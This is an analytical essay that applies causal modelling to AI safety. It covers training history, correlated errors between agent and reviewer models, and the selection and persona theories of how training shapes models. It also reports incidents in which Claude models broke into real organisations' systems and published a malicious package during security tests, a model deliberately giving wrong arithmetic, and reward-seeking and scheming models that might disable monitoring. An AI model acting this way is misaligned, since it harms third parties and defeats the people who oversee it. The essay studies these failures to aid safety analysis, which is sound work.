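Leaving out one of a variable's possible values can hide a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who obey the highest-ranking officer when orders conflict. If the variable for each officer has only the values "orders a march" and "gives no order", the model cannot represent a conflict, so it needs a third value for some other order. Similarly, a variable for whether an AI agent's system prompt asks for deletions should distinguish a prompt that doesn't mention them from one that forbids them. Otherwise the analyst cannot study cases where the user and developer disagree.

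Including too many values also causes trouble. In another of their examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. If the coffee had been poisoned, survival would have depended on the antidote, so a definition that allows any imagined circumstances makes the antidote a cause of survival, though most people disagree.

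Halpern and Hitchcock handle this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. To show that something caused an event, one may imagine only situations at least as normal as the real one. Poisoned coffee is less normal than unpoisoned coffee, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause. Similarly, if 100 doctors at a hospital could have treated a patient and none did, only the assigned doctor counts as a cause of the continued illness under the ranking, although treatment by any of the other 99 would have helped just as much.

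"Normal" here can mean what usually happens, what morality or an institution's rules require, or how a part is supposed to work. If a seat belt that meets the legal standard breaks in an extreme crash, the law treats the crash as the cause of death, but a belt below the standard may be judged a cause.

In safety work, what usually happens is a poor guide to which possibilities are serious. Attackers deliberately create unusual situations, and an agent meets rare ones if enough people use it. A bodyguard should keep carrying an antidote even though it does nothing on days when there is no poison. It seems better to include every value a variable could take in the situations the stated question covers.

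### How an added variable can reverse a verdict

These tests leave the modeller what Halpern and Hitchcock call "considerable leeway", because no set of variables is uniquely correct. This matters most when judging what caused a particular event.

Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, works through a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. We want to say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. But the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so asking what would have happened without it does not identify the cause.

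Halpern uses a definition he developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, a throw is a cause if the shattering depends on it once certain other variables are held at chosen values. As a safeguard, the bottle must also still shatter with the throw in place when variables between the throw and the bottle are put back to their actual values.

A simple model has three variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT) and the bottle shatters (BS).

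BS = max(ST, BT)

If we hold ST at 0, the bottle shatters exactly when Billy throws, so his throw is a cause. The same argument works for Suzy, and the model cannot tell them apart. Now add two variables, for whether Suzy's rock hits (SH) and whether Billy's rock hits an intact bottle (BH):

SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

With ST held at 0 again, the shattering still depends on Billy's throw, but the safeguard now fails. In reality Billy's rock did not hit an intact bottle, so BH was 0. When we set BH back to 0, the bottle survives even though Billy has thrown, so his throw no longer counts as a cause. Suzy's throw passes. With BT held at 0, the bottle shatters exactly when she throws, and it still shatters when we set SH and BH back to their real values of 1 and 0.

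The same puzzle could arise if two coding agents share a disk and both issue a command to delete the same folder. A causal model that includes only the two commands and the loss treats the commands alike. Adding a variable for which command ran while the folder still existed separates them, and log timestamps may supply its value. Knowing which command deleted the folder is of limited use to someone who wants to protect it, though, because blocking only the faster agent would not have saved it.

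Halpern also proves that adding variables can make such a verdict alternate endlessly. Suppose A and B are unconnected events that both occur. We add a variable X that is always 1 in practice, and B would fail to occur only if A and X were both 0. Everything that was true of A and B alone remains true. But if we hold X at 0, B depends on A, so A is now a cause of B. Adding another variable can cancel this, adding a further one can restore it, and so on.

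Taking normality into account limits how adding variables can change which factors count as causes. Halpern proves that if any departure of the new variables from their actual values would be less normal than what happened, adding them never turns a single factor that is not a cause into one, however many are added. It can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as it did with Billy's throw. Halpern calls the assumption strong but thinks it often reasonable, because the things we fail to mention are usually behaving as expected. The assumption is less safe in an investigation, where the overlooked variable may well be the one that was abnormal, such as a sandbox that was off when it should have been on.

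### An invented case: a faulty reward and an ambiguous instruction

The effects of interventions are steadier than verdicts about "the cause", as an example with invented numbers shows. R is a faulty training reward, and A is an ambiguous instruction from the user. The chance that the agent does harm in a task depends on both:

| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous instruction (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reward | 1% | 5% |
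| Faulty reward (R) | 3% | 40% |

The developer trained the deployed model with the faulty reward, and 10% of tasks contain an ambiguous instruction. The model therefore does harm in 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7% of tasks. The possible repairs compare as follows:

- Removing A, so that every instruction is clear, leaves 3%.
- Removing R, by retraining with a sound reward, leaves 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%.
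- Removing both leaves 1%.

An analyst who can test only the deployed model will vary the instructions and correctly find that harm jumps from 3% to 40% when they are ambiguous. R shows no effect in these tests because every run uses weights that came from the faulty reward. The analyst would naturally recommend teaching users to write more clearly, which removes at most 3.7 percentage points of harm, while retraining removes 5.3.

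The two reductions add up to 9 points, more than the 6.7 there are to remove. They overlap because much of the harm requires both causes, so removing either one prevents it. It is therefore a mistake to divide the harm between training and the prompt as though their shares had to add up to 100%.

R's effect is also unstable, adding 2 percentage points of harm when instructions are clear and 35 when they are ambiguous. If the developer had compared the two rewards only on test tasks with clear instructions, the fault would have looked minor. If the product then reached less careful users and 30% of instructions were ambiguous, harm would rise to 14.1% with the faulty reward but only 2.2% with the sound one.

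### When to stop adding variables

One workable rule is to stop adding variables when another would not change the answer to the stated question. In the invented case, suppose the question is how much harm clearer instructions would prevent in the deployed model. The answer is 3.7 points. Adding R to the graph does not change it, because R has only one value in that model, so the analyst can stop at A. Accident investigators' stopping rules also consider who can act on a finding.

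If the question is instead how to bring harm below 2%, a graph containing only A gives no solution, because removing A still leaves 3%. Adding R, the faulty reward, makes retraining the answer, so R belongs in the graph. The reward may have been faulty because an engineer was in a hurry. Once the reward is known, the hurry makes no difference to how often this model does harm, so it can be left out unless the question is how to avoid faulty rewards in future.

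In this case the reward screens off the hurry, meaning that once the reward is fixed, the hurry makes no further difference to the harm. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance and uses it to explain why sciences can work at different levels. For example, the pressure of a thin gas depends on its temperature and volume, and once those are fixed, the position of each molecule hardly matters. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea and emphasises that the irrelevance can be partial, so that some finer details still matter. The engineer's hurry would be only partly irrelevant if it had also led to a badly written system prompt, because it could then contribute to the harm even with the reward fixed.

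Halpern and Hitchcock similarly argue that if a verdict stays the same in every model richer than a given one, there is strong reason to accept the given model as sufficient. They suggest that inserting a step into an existing route, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, doesn't change the verdict. In the bottle example, the verdict changed because the new variables created a new route, from Suzy's hit to Billy's miss. An analyst short of time should therefore look for missing routes before adding detail to known ones.

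The rule has two weaknesses. An analyst who adds variables one at a time can miss a pair that matters only together, like the gene and its backup. And nobody can try every possible variable, so stopping always rests partly on the assumption that the untried ones are irrelevant. Halpern accepts this assumption because we would probably have noticed those variables already if they mattered. His argument is persuasive for bottles, which people have long experience with, but weaker for a model whose developer has published little about its training.

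### Does the modeller decide what causes what?

If the verdict about Billy depends on which variables are in the model, causation may seem to depend on the modeller's choice. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* raises a version of this worry, noting that Woodward's notion of what would happen under an intervention appears, at least initially, to be relative to a model.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. Anyone can in principle check the equations by intervening. For example, an analyst may leave R out of the graph, but if retraining leaves 1.4% of tasks harmful, an equation that gives 3% is wrong.

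A dispute between the philosopher Ned Hall and Halpern shows how such a check works. In Halpern's version of the example, Alice asks Betty which party she prefers and David asks Edward. Both people prefer the Democrats. If we replace Alice's report with a variable for whether the two reports agree, we can calculate Betty's recorded preference from that variable and David's report, and David's report becomes a cause of Betty's entry. Hall calls this kind of result "plainly silly", and for this survey it is. But the new model would be right if nobody had asked Betty, and the clerk had worked out her preference from David's report after a friend revealed only that she and Edward agree. The two surveys leave identical records, but if David had reported "Republican", Betty's entry would have changed only in the second. The right model therefore depends on how the entry was produced, not on the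 modeller's preferences.

Using normality to select causes gives the modeller more freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeller could make almost any claim about the cause of an event false by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal. They rely on legal standards and evidence about how people judge normality to constrain the ranking. For safety purposes, reporting what each intervention would do is a simpler protection, because those results don't depend on such a ranking.

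An analyst can still mislead readers by choosing a convenient question. For example, a developer could study only the deployed model, accurately report that ambiguous instructions raise harm from 3% to 40%, and leave readers to blame the users. To catch this, readers need to know what the analyst held fixed, so a causal graph should come with a list of the variables that could have differed but were never varied. In this example, the important entry would be the training reward.

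## Why training history can matter once the weights are fixed

Analysts rarely vary the training reward, because that requires training another model. For many questions about a deployed system, they also have a good argument for not varying it.

### The case for stopping at the weights

The program that runs a language model uses its weights, the context and a random draw. It has no access to old rewards or pretraining text. Write W for the weights, X for the context, H for the training history and Y for the output. Then

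P(Y | W, X, H) = P(Y | W, X)

Once an analyst knows a model's weights and context, learning how the developer trained it adds nothing to a prediction of its next output. If two developers trained their models differently but ended up with identical weights, both models would issue the command to delete "old_runs" with the same probability in the same context.

Screening off follows here from how the software works, whereas in most sciences it is approximate, as it is for the pressure of a gas. The developer's decisions also affect the output through the system prompt, but the system prompt is part of X.

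An analyst with access to the model can therefore measure the effect of the line about needless questions without knowing anything about training. Stories about training are also easy to invent, as the rival accounts of the lost folder showed.

The equation needs the complete weights and context, though. W has to be the weights that actually ran, which a product name may not identify (Guillemot's session used three models). X has to include every memory file and tool result, some of which a log may omit. Someone who knows only part of W or X can still learn something about the system's behaviour from its training history.

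### Weights that nobody can read

An analyst can have every one of the weights on a disk and still not know the useful things about them. Nobody can look up the contexts in which a model would delete a folder. What the analyst has is a set of results from the contexts somebody tried. For an untried context, the best prediction is an average over the weights the model might have, as far as the analyst can tell:

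P(Y | X, H) = Σ P(Y | w, X) × P(w | H), summed over the possible weights w

The history appears on the right-hand side because it changes how probable each w is. For example, Déletang and colleagues' agent A chose its direction by the type of floor. Someone who knew that every sand maze in training had its pill on the left would have known to test the agent in a sand maze with the pill on the right. After running that test, they would no longer have needed the history.

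Training history can matter when ordinary tests cannot tell two kinds of model apart. A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a model acts exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 50 models trained against sound graders become reward-seeking, compared with 1 in 4 of those trained for a long time against graders that are easy to fool. Passing a thousand tests would not change either estimate, because reward-seeking models would pass them too. An evaluator would need the training history to know whether the risk is 2% or 25%.

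In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research built a test that does separate the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a choice between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. If the first copy breaks the promise more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The team used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

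They applied this to two checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. The late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The gap is more informative than either rate alone because both sets of documents mention honesty, which probably makes it more salient. The grader's influence also tended to increase during the run on 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between evaluations.

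Training history matters much less once a model has been through this test, because the analyst has measured the relevant property of W directly. Before then, the amount and kind of RL the model went through is one of the few clues to whether the test is worth running.

### Later models, and models that learn from earlier ones

The screening-off argument assumes that W stays the same. A developer who asks what the next model will do is asking about weights that do not exist yet, and can predict them only from the training that will produce them. General claims that a certain kind of training tends to produce certain behaviour also depend on training history. In the invented case of the faulty reward and the ambiguous instruction, no test of the deployed model could reveal the reward's effect.

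The history also matters when a model's outputs return as training data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faulty reward adds a bad habit to 1% of outputs in every generation, and that each new model also inherits 80% of its predecessor's rate by training on the predecessor's text. The first model shows the habit in 1% of outputs, the second in 1.8% and the third in 2.44%. If the developer repairs the reward before training the fourth, the habit still appears in 1.95% of that model's outputs. An analyst who checked only the fourth model's rewards would find nothing wrong. The graph needs an arrow from each model's outputs to the next model's data.

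OpenAI found a feedback loop when it traced its models' goblin habit. Pretraining text may also carry influence between model generations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that this text includes information about earlier chatbots, which appears to influence how current assistants behave.

### Two systems with a shared past

Many developers have one model check another's work. How much safety this adds depends on whether the two models fail on the same tasks. Suppose a coding agent and its reviewer were pretrained on the same data, which contained almost nothing about one kind of file system. Suppose also that 2% of all tasks involve that kind of file system.

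| | Share of tasks | Agent errs | Reviewer misses an error | Both fail, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | 2% | 60% | 80% | 0.96% |
| Other tasks | 98% | 0.8% | 4% | 0.03% |
| All tasks | 100% | 1.98% | 5.52% | 0.99% |

The reviewer misses half of the agent's own errors because they are concentrated in the tasks where the reviewer is weakest. About 1% of tasks therefore end in an uncaught error, nine times the 0.11% an engineer might expect from multiplying the two averages (1.98% × 5.52%). The 5.52% is accurate as an average over all tasks, and planting errors evenly across tasks would confirm it.

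Adding another reviewer from the same family barely helps. If it has the same miss rates and fails independently of the first reviewer within each kind of task, uncaught errors fall only to 0.77%. Replacing the original reviewer with one that misses 10% of errors on every kind of task would cut them to 0.20%, even though its average miss rate is almost twice as high.

Screening off still holds for each single task. Given both sets of weights and the context, one model's random draw is independent of the other's. The failures become correlated across tasks because the same gap in the training data shaped both sets of weights. An analyst could leave out the history by adding a variable for whether a task falls in the blind spot, but would first have to find the blind spot, and the shared training data is the obvious place to look.

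Real models do make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face data and 60% on Helm data, about double the baseline rates or more. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, and one pair of closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, which makes pairing the two best available models a less promising solution.

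Correlated errors between models do not prove that a shared training history is to blame. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible explanations. However, part of the correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any training.

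A single model's errors also don't always come in the clusters that missing knowledge would produce. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model gets right or wrong together. Answers drawn independently from one model showed no detectable groups. Groups appeared when all the questions in one pass over the benchmark shared a random seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. A shared cause of this kind is in the context or the sampling settings, where it is easy to change.

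Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for such alternatives. They wanted a measure of how differently two models produce text, and they used a compression program to get it. If C(x) is the length of a text after compression, the distance between two texts is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

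Two answers that compress to 100 bytes each and to 110 bytes together have a distance of 0.1, because the second adds little to the first. If they compress to 190 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou also compared shuffled copies of each answer to remove the part of the distance that comes only from which characters a model uses.

Researchers measured distances between 38 models on 100 open-ended prompts, then counted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. For each pair, they corrected for how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other 36 models. Models further apart shared fewer errors on every benchmark, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The corrected rate of shared errors fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. The effect is modest, and it was clearly different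 from zero on only four of the ten individual benchmarks. The distance can reflect prompting and sampling as well as training. But a developer choosing a reviewer can compute it without any training records, unlike most evidence of shared training history.

### Drawing training into the graph

So far the whole training history has been a single node. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, gives rules for drawing it in more detail. Each ordinary variable gets one extra parent, a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that sets the ordinary variable's value. An arrow runs from one mechanism variable to another wherever changing the first rule would change the second.

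Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left wins it with probability 0.30. A mouse that has learned the layout goes right. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the figures reverse and the mouse learns to go left. So there is an arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing. There is another from the ice, because a floor that usually sent the mouse the wrong way would also change its choice.

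Both arrows point backwards relative to the order of events in the maze. The mouse reaches the cheese after it chooses, but its rule for choosing depends on the rule for placing the cheese. This dependence distinguishes an agent from something that merely has effects. A rock may happen to block a pipe perfectly, but the rock would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. Kenton and colleagues describe an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

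The graph can also distinguish an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so the ice mattered only as a means. The cheese has no downstream effects to cut, and the mouse keeps adapting to the cheese's location. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese "terminal". They find the arrows by changing one variable, holding all but one of the others fixed, and checking whether the remaining variable responds.

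The mouse needs time to learn, so the change has to last for many rounds. Changing the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a habit, doesn't show why it has that habit. Similarly, if somebody converts a heater into a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, but designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat counts as an agent only when considered together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues classify most RL systems the same way, since the frozen policy usually fails the test for agency unless its training process is included.

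This is why the test is about what would have happened under different training. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the agent in the invented session deletes folders because tidiness used to score well. Changing the grader now has no effect, because the weights no longer respond to it. The analyst has to ask what the agent would do if its graders had penalised the loss of unmentioned files throughout training. If it would not delete the folders, the deletions were a response to the score. If it would still delete them, perhaps because it had picked up the habit from careless scripts, the score for tidiness was not the reason.

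Language models are less rigid than thermostats, though. A model told in its prompt that the disk has no backups may choose a different command, so it can adapt somewhat with its weights fixed. Højmark and colleagues' method is an intermediate case because it relies on a small amount of further training.

Leaving out the mechanism variables can produce the wrong safety verdict. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal for a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded from an ordinary graph that this system has no incentive to change people's opinions. That may be right if the designers obtained the user model in some independent way. If they trained it on past clicks, as is common, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predictions, and through them the system's policy. The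 ordinary graph is the same in both cases because it doesn't show where the user model came from.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to the method using an example with the same structure as the mouse's. The algorithm finds an agent when the graph includes mechanism variables and none when it leaves them out, although the two graphs describe essentially the same system. The paper's alternative measures the degree of goal-directedness from an ordinary graph. Kenton and colleagues accept the related point that if the modeller omits the thing an agent pursues, the algorithm will label one of its causes as the goal. The objection seems serious for anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer to whether something is an agent, but it is less serious for an analyst who has already fixed the question, because a graph without mechanism variables then cannot express claims about different training.

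### Which patterns does training strengthen?

An arrow from the reward to the weights doesn't specify how the reward changes them. In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict these changes.

Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", a piece of the model's computation that influences what the model does. One model can contain many such patterns. During RL, a pattern produces actions, the grader turns their results into a reward, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The last node in the graph is the pattern's influence after deployment. To make a prediction, the analyst asks which patterns' actions in training would do most to bring about that influence.

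Three families of pattern do well on this measure:

- A fitness-seeker picks whichever action makes its own selection most likely, or aims for something just before selection in the graph, such as reward.
- A schemer also acts so as to be selected, but as a means to some long-term goal that it can pursue better after deployment.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower habits that happened to earn reward in training.

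A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge could each have produced the same tidy-up during the invented agent's training. The fitness-seeker deletes the folder because a grader will probably prefer a tidy project. The schemer deletes it because good scores lead to deployment. The kludge deletes it because deleting old-looking folders used to earn points. Selection cannot separate patterns that behave identically, so we need further assumptions about which ones training tends to find. A single aim that applies to every task might be strengthened by every task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer has to keep working out that reward serves its long-term goal, and that extra step might fade because it is never necessary for scoring well in training. These arguments are plausible, but they are not based on measurements.

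The three behave differently after deployment. A kludge probably goes on deleting old-looking folders and is unlikely to do anything more inventive. A schemer might disable the monitoring that could lead to its correction. A fitness-seeker is harder to predict when nobody is grading it, though it may well act as if somebody were. An analyst who records only that a model cheats on tests, and not which of the three it is, has therefore left out the variable that matters most for a forecast.

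Screening off helps again in deciding what a fitness-seeker would pursue. Standard RL strengthens an action in proportion to its "return", the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards often counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Reward affects selection only through the return, so a pattern that pursues the return on each action should do at least as well as one that pursues the total reward for the task. When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two pursuits are the same. They can differ when the training software limits how much any single action can change the weights. A model whose actions each serve only their own return might find it harder to carry out a long plan against its developer, so a detail of the training code that looks purely technical could belong in a safety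 graph.

In 2026 Mallen published a clarification of the model that described what he thought it leaves out. An AI system that reasons at length about its own goals may end up with goals that training never selected, and Mallen allows that such reflection could be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He also compares AI systems with people, who get much of their motivation from culture rather than from the environment their ancestors evolved in. AI systems that share memories, exchange messages and keep learning after deployment could pass on goals in a similar way.

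The objections from reflection and continual learning affect the graph differently. Reflection takes place in the context, so at each step the weights and the full context still screen off the training history, but a forecaster doesn't have that context in advance. Continual learning changes the weights, so what happens in deployment becomes part of the training history.

### Which character does training select?

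Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic give more weight to pretraining. According to their persona selection model, a language model that learns to predict text also learns to simulate the people and characters who produce it, including fictional AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

Under the persona model, a training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If fine-tuning rewards a model for writing insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, that suggests the Assistant could well be a malicious character. This would explain emergent misalignment, the surprising finding that models trained on insecure code go on to express a wish to harm humans. When researchers trained a model on the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broader misalignment did not appear. This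 fits the persona model, since writing insecure code on request is compatible with being helpful.

Marks and colleagues offer other evidence that pretraining supplies the characters:

- Models that researchers fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a speaker from the nineteenth century would.
- When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with making paperclips. That goal is a cliché of stories about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see what in later training would reward it.
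- In GPT-4o, an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.
- Tice and colleagues (2026) added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data and got a worse-behaved assistant. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved ones improved it.

The Tice result is the most direct evidence about the causal graph, because the researchers changed the pretraining text and observed the effect after all later training.

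Other findings fit the persona model less neatly. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Its pretrained version typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text in the user's turn. Training can also create skilled behaviour with no characters to draw on, as it does in programs that learn chess only by playing. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of RL could allow goals that belong to no character. In its own summary, Anthropic also questions how complete the persona model is and whether it will stay accurate.

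### Evidence that would separate the two models

In the persona model's causal graph, the important parts of the training history are the pretraining text and what each later example implies about a character, while in the behavioral selection model's graph they are the graders, the rewards and the rule for updating the weights. Some well-known results fit both models. For example, asking for insecure code in the training prompt works under the persona model for the reason just given. It also works under the selection model, because a pattern that simply follows instructions now earns the same reward as one that cheats, so training no longer favours cheating.

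They disagree more clearly about the invented agent. If it deletes folders because training selected a careless character, it should be careless elsewhere too, perhaps by skipping tests or overwriting settings. If it deletes them because its graders never checked unmentioned files, it should be careful wherever the graders did look. An analyst can test this without retraining anything. Other comparisons require control over training:

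| What the developer changes | Persona model expects | Behavioral selection model expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, with the same RL afterwards | A lasting difference in character | A difference that shrinks as RL continues, if one pattern earns clearly more reward |
| Amount of RL against the same flawed graders | Little change, unless the rewarded acts imply a different character | A steady move towards whatever the graders reward |
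| Reward for an act that suggests bad character | Bad behaviour in unrelated settings | Bad behaviour where it earned reward, or where the pattern behind it applies |

The Tice result supports the persona model on the first comparison, though it doesn't show how much of the difference RL would erase. On the second, the o3 checkpoints support the selection model, since grader-following rose as RL went on. A defender of the persona model could reply that RL had selected the character of an exam candidate who writes whatever the marker wants. That may be true, but a theory is hard to test if a character can be found to fit any result. One commenter on the essay *RL creates split personas*, who had worked on the o3 measurements, was unsure what the persona model would have predicted beforehand.

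On the third comparison, the same commenter cites Anthropic's August risk report, in which training Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real reward hacks made it very reward-seeking but not broadly malicious. This result fits the selection model better, at least for that mixture of training tasks.

*RL creates split personas* proposes a combination of training effects. Training on tasks that reward cheating strengthens both a general tendency to cheat and a narrower tendency to cheat in situations like those tasks. Other training cancels much of the general tendency, but part of the narrower one survives. The resulting model behaves like a well-meaning assistant in ordinary conversation and like a ruthless one in difficult coding tasks. The essay presents this framing confidently but calls it far from proven.

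An explanation based on training history can make a testable prediction. In one of the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and carried on. If RL had rewarded that conclusion only in complex tasks, the model should judge correctly when asked directly whether such an environment is real, but still decide that it is a simulation when the task requires a break-in. A model with one consistent character that had made an honest mistake about its surroundings should give the same answer both times.

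## Testing causes in the prompt, the context and the environment

Anthropic ran something close to this test when it investigated the incident. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the session and asked whether it came from real systems. It also ran many other experiments that changed the model's input text but not its weights. These experiments can test the prompt, the tool outputs, the model's own earlier steps and the software around it. However, each method misses some causes, and in this case the choice of method changed the diagnosis.

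### Two diagnoses of the same incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to find secret information hidden in a fictional network. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the internet open. Nothing in the prompt limited where the model could search.

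Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. After the environment shut down its target, an unreleased research model went looking for it and broke into a stranger's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then reached a security company's database.

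Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model in a test. The prompt had misled the models, and most of them wrote that they were in a simulation. On 9 September the company revised its judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident and blamed two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in favour of what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The company also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

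The misconfiguration is still a cause under the new diagnosis, and Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment. The misconfiguration explains why the models attacked real systems rather than simulated ones, but it explains much less about why they carried on when a careful agent would have stopped. Sealing one test environment also does not change how a model responds to similar evidence elsewhere.

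The two diagnoses also imply different causal graphs for Mythos 5:

- July: misleading prompt, open internet → belief in a simulation → attack
- September: weights, context → stated belief in a simulation; weights, context → attack

If the July graph is right, correcting the belief should stop the attack. In the September graph, the stated belief and the attack have common causes, so changing what the model writes about its surroundings may not change what it does.

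### Reading the reasoning

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on explaining suspicious behaviour, treats it as a rich source of hypotheses but not always a faithful account of what drove the behaviour, and tests the hypotheses with experiments.

Taken alone, Mythos 5's chain of thought supports the July diagnosis. The model described the latest tool output as part of a simulation in 72% of actions, did not address whether it was real in 27%, and clearly labelled it as a sign of the real internet in about 1% (three cases). Anthropic then showed each output on its own to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies answered "real" for 79% of the outputs. They had the same weights as the original, so something in the context of the original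 session must have changed how the model interpreted the outputs.

That something may not have been bias. The copies were asked directly, whereas the original model raised the matter only when it chose to. This cannot explain much of the gap, because the share of "real" readings is still below 2% if we exclude the actions in which the model took no position. A more serious difference is that the copies had not seen the statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a good reason to expect a simulation.

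Suppose, with invented numbers, that this statement made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and that each tool output was only twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent outputs would multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷ = 128, which is enough to outweigh the statement. But the outputs are not independent if the designers might have built a faithful replica, since then all of them would look real. A model could therefore reasonably keep believing the statement for longer, though it would then have good reason to check, and Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically. I would be more confident about the size of the bias if the copies had received the original prompt along with each output.

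The research model spent about 50,000 tokens on tests and still wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Separate copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model judged only 31% to be real in its own reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, so an unlucky random draw is a poor explanation for the error.

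A model's written reasoning can also cause its behaviour, because it enters the context before the model acts. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested this by replacing the reasoning. Its prompts gave models a motive to fail on purpose, for example by warning that correct answers would remove their arithmetic abilities. GPT-4o-mini correctly worked out that 385 + 898 = 1283 and then chose 1265. Replacing its reasoning restored the right answer, so the reasoning was a cause of the wrong one. But on some coding tasks, models wrote that they would fail and then submitted correct code, and replacing the reasoning made no difference. An analyst therefore has to check for each kind of task whether the reasoning caused the behaviour.

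### Asking the model

An investigator can also cut a record short at some point, insert a question from a human and sample the model's replies. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 session, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of replies that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to publishing the package. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published it, around action 1,400.

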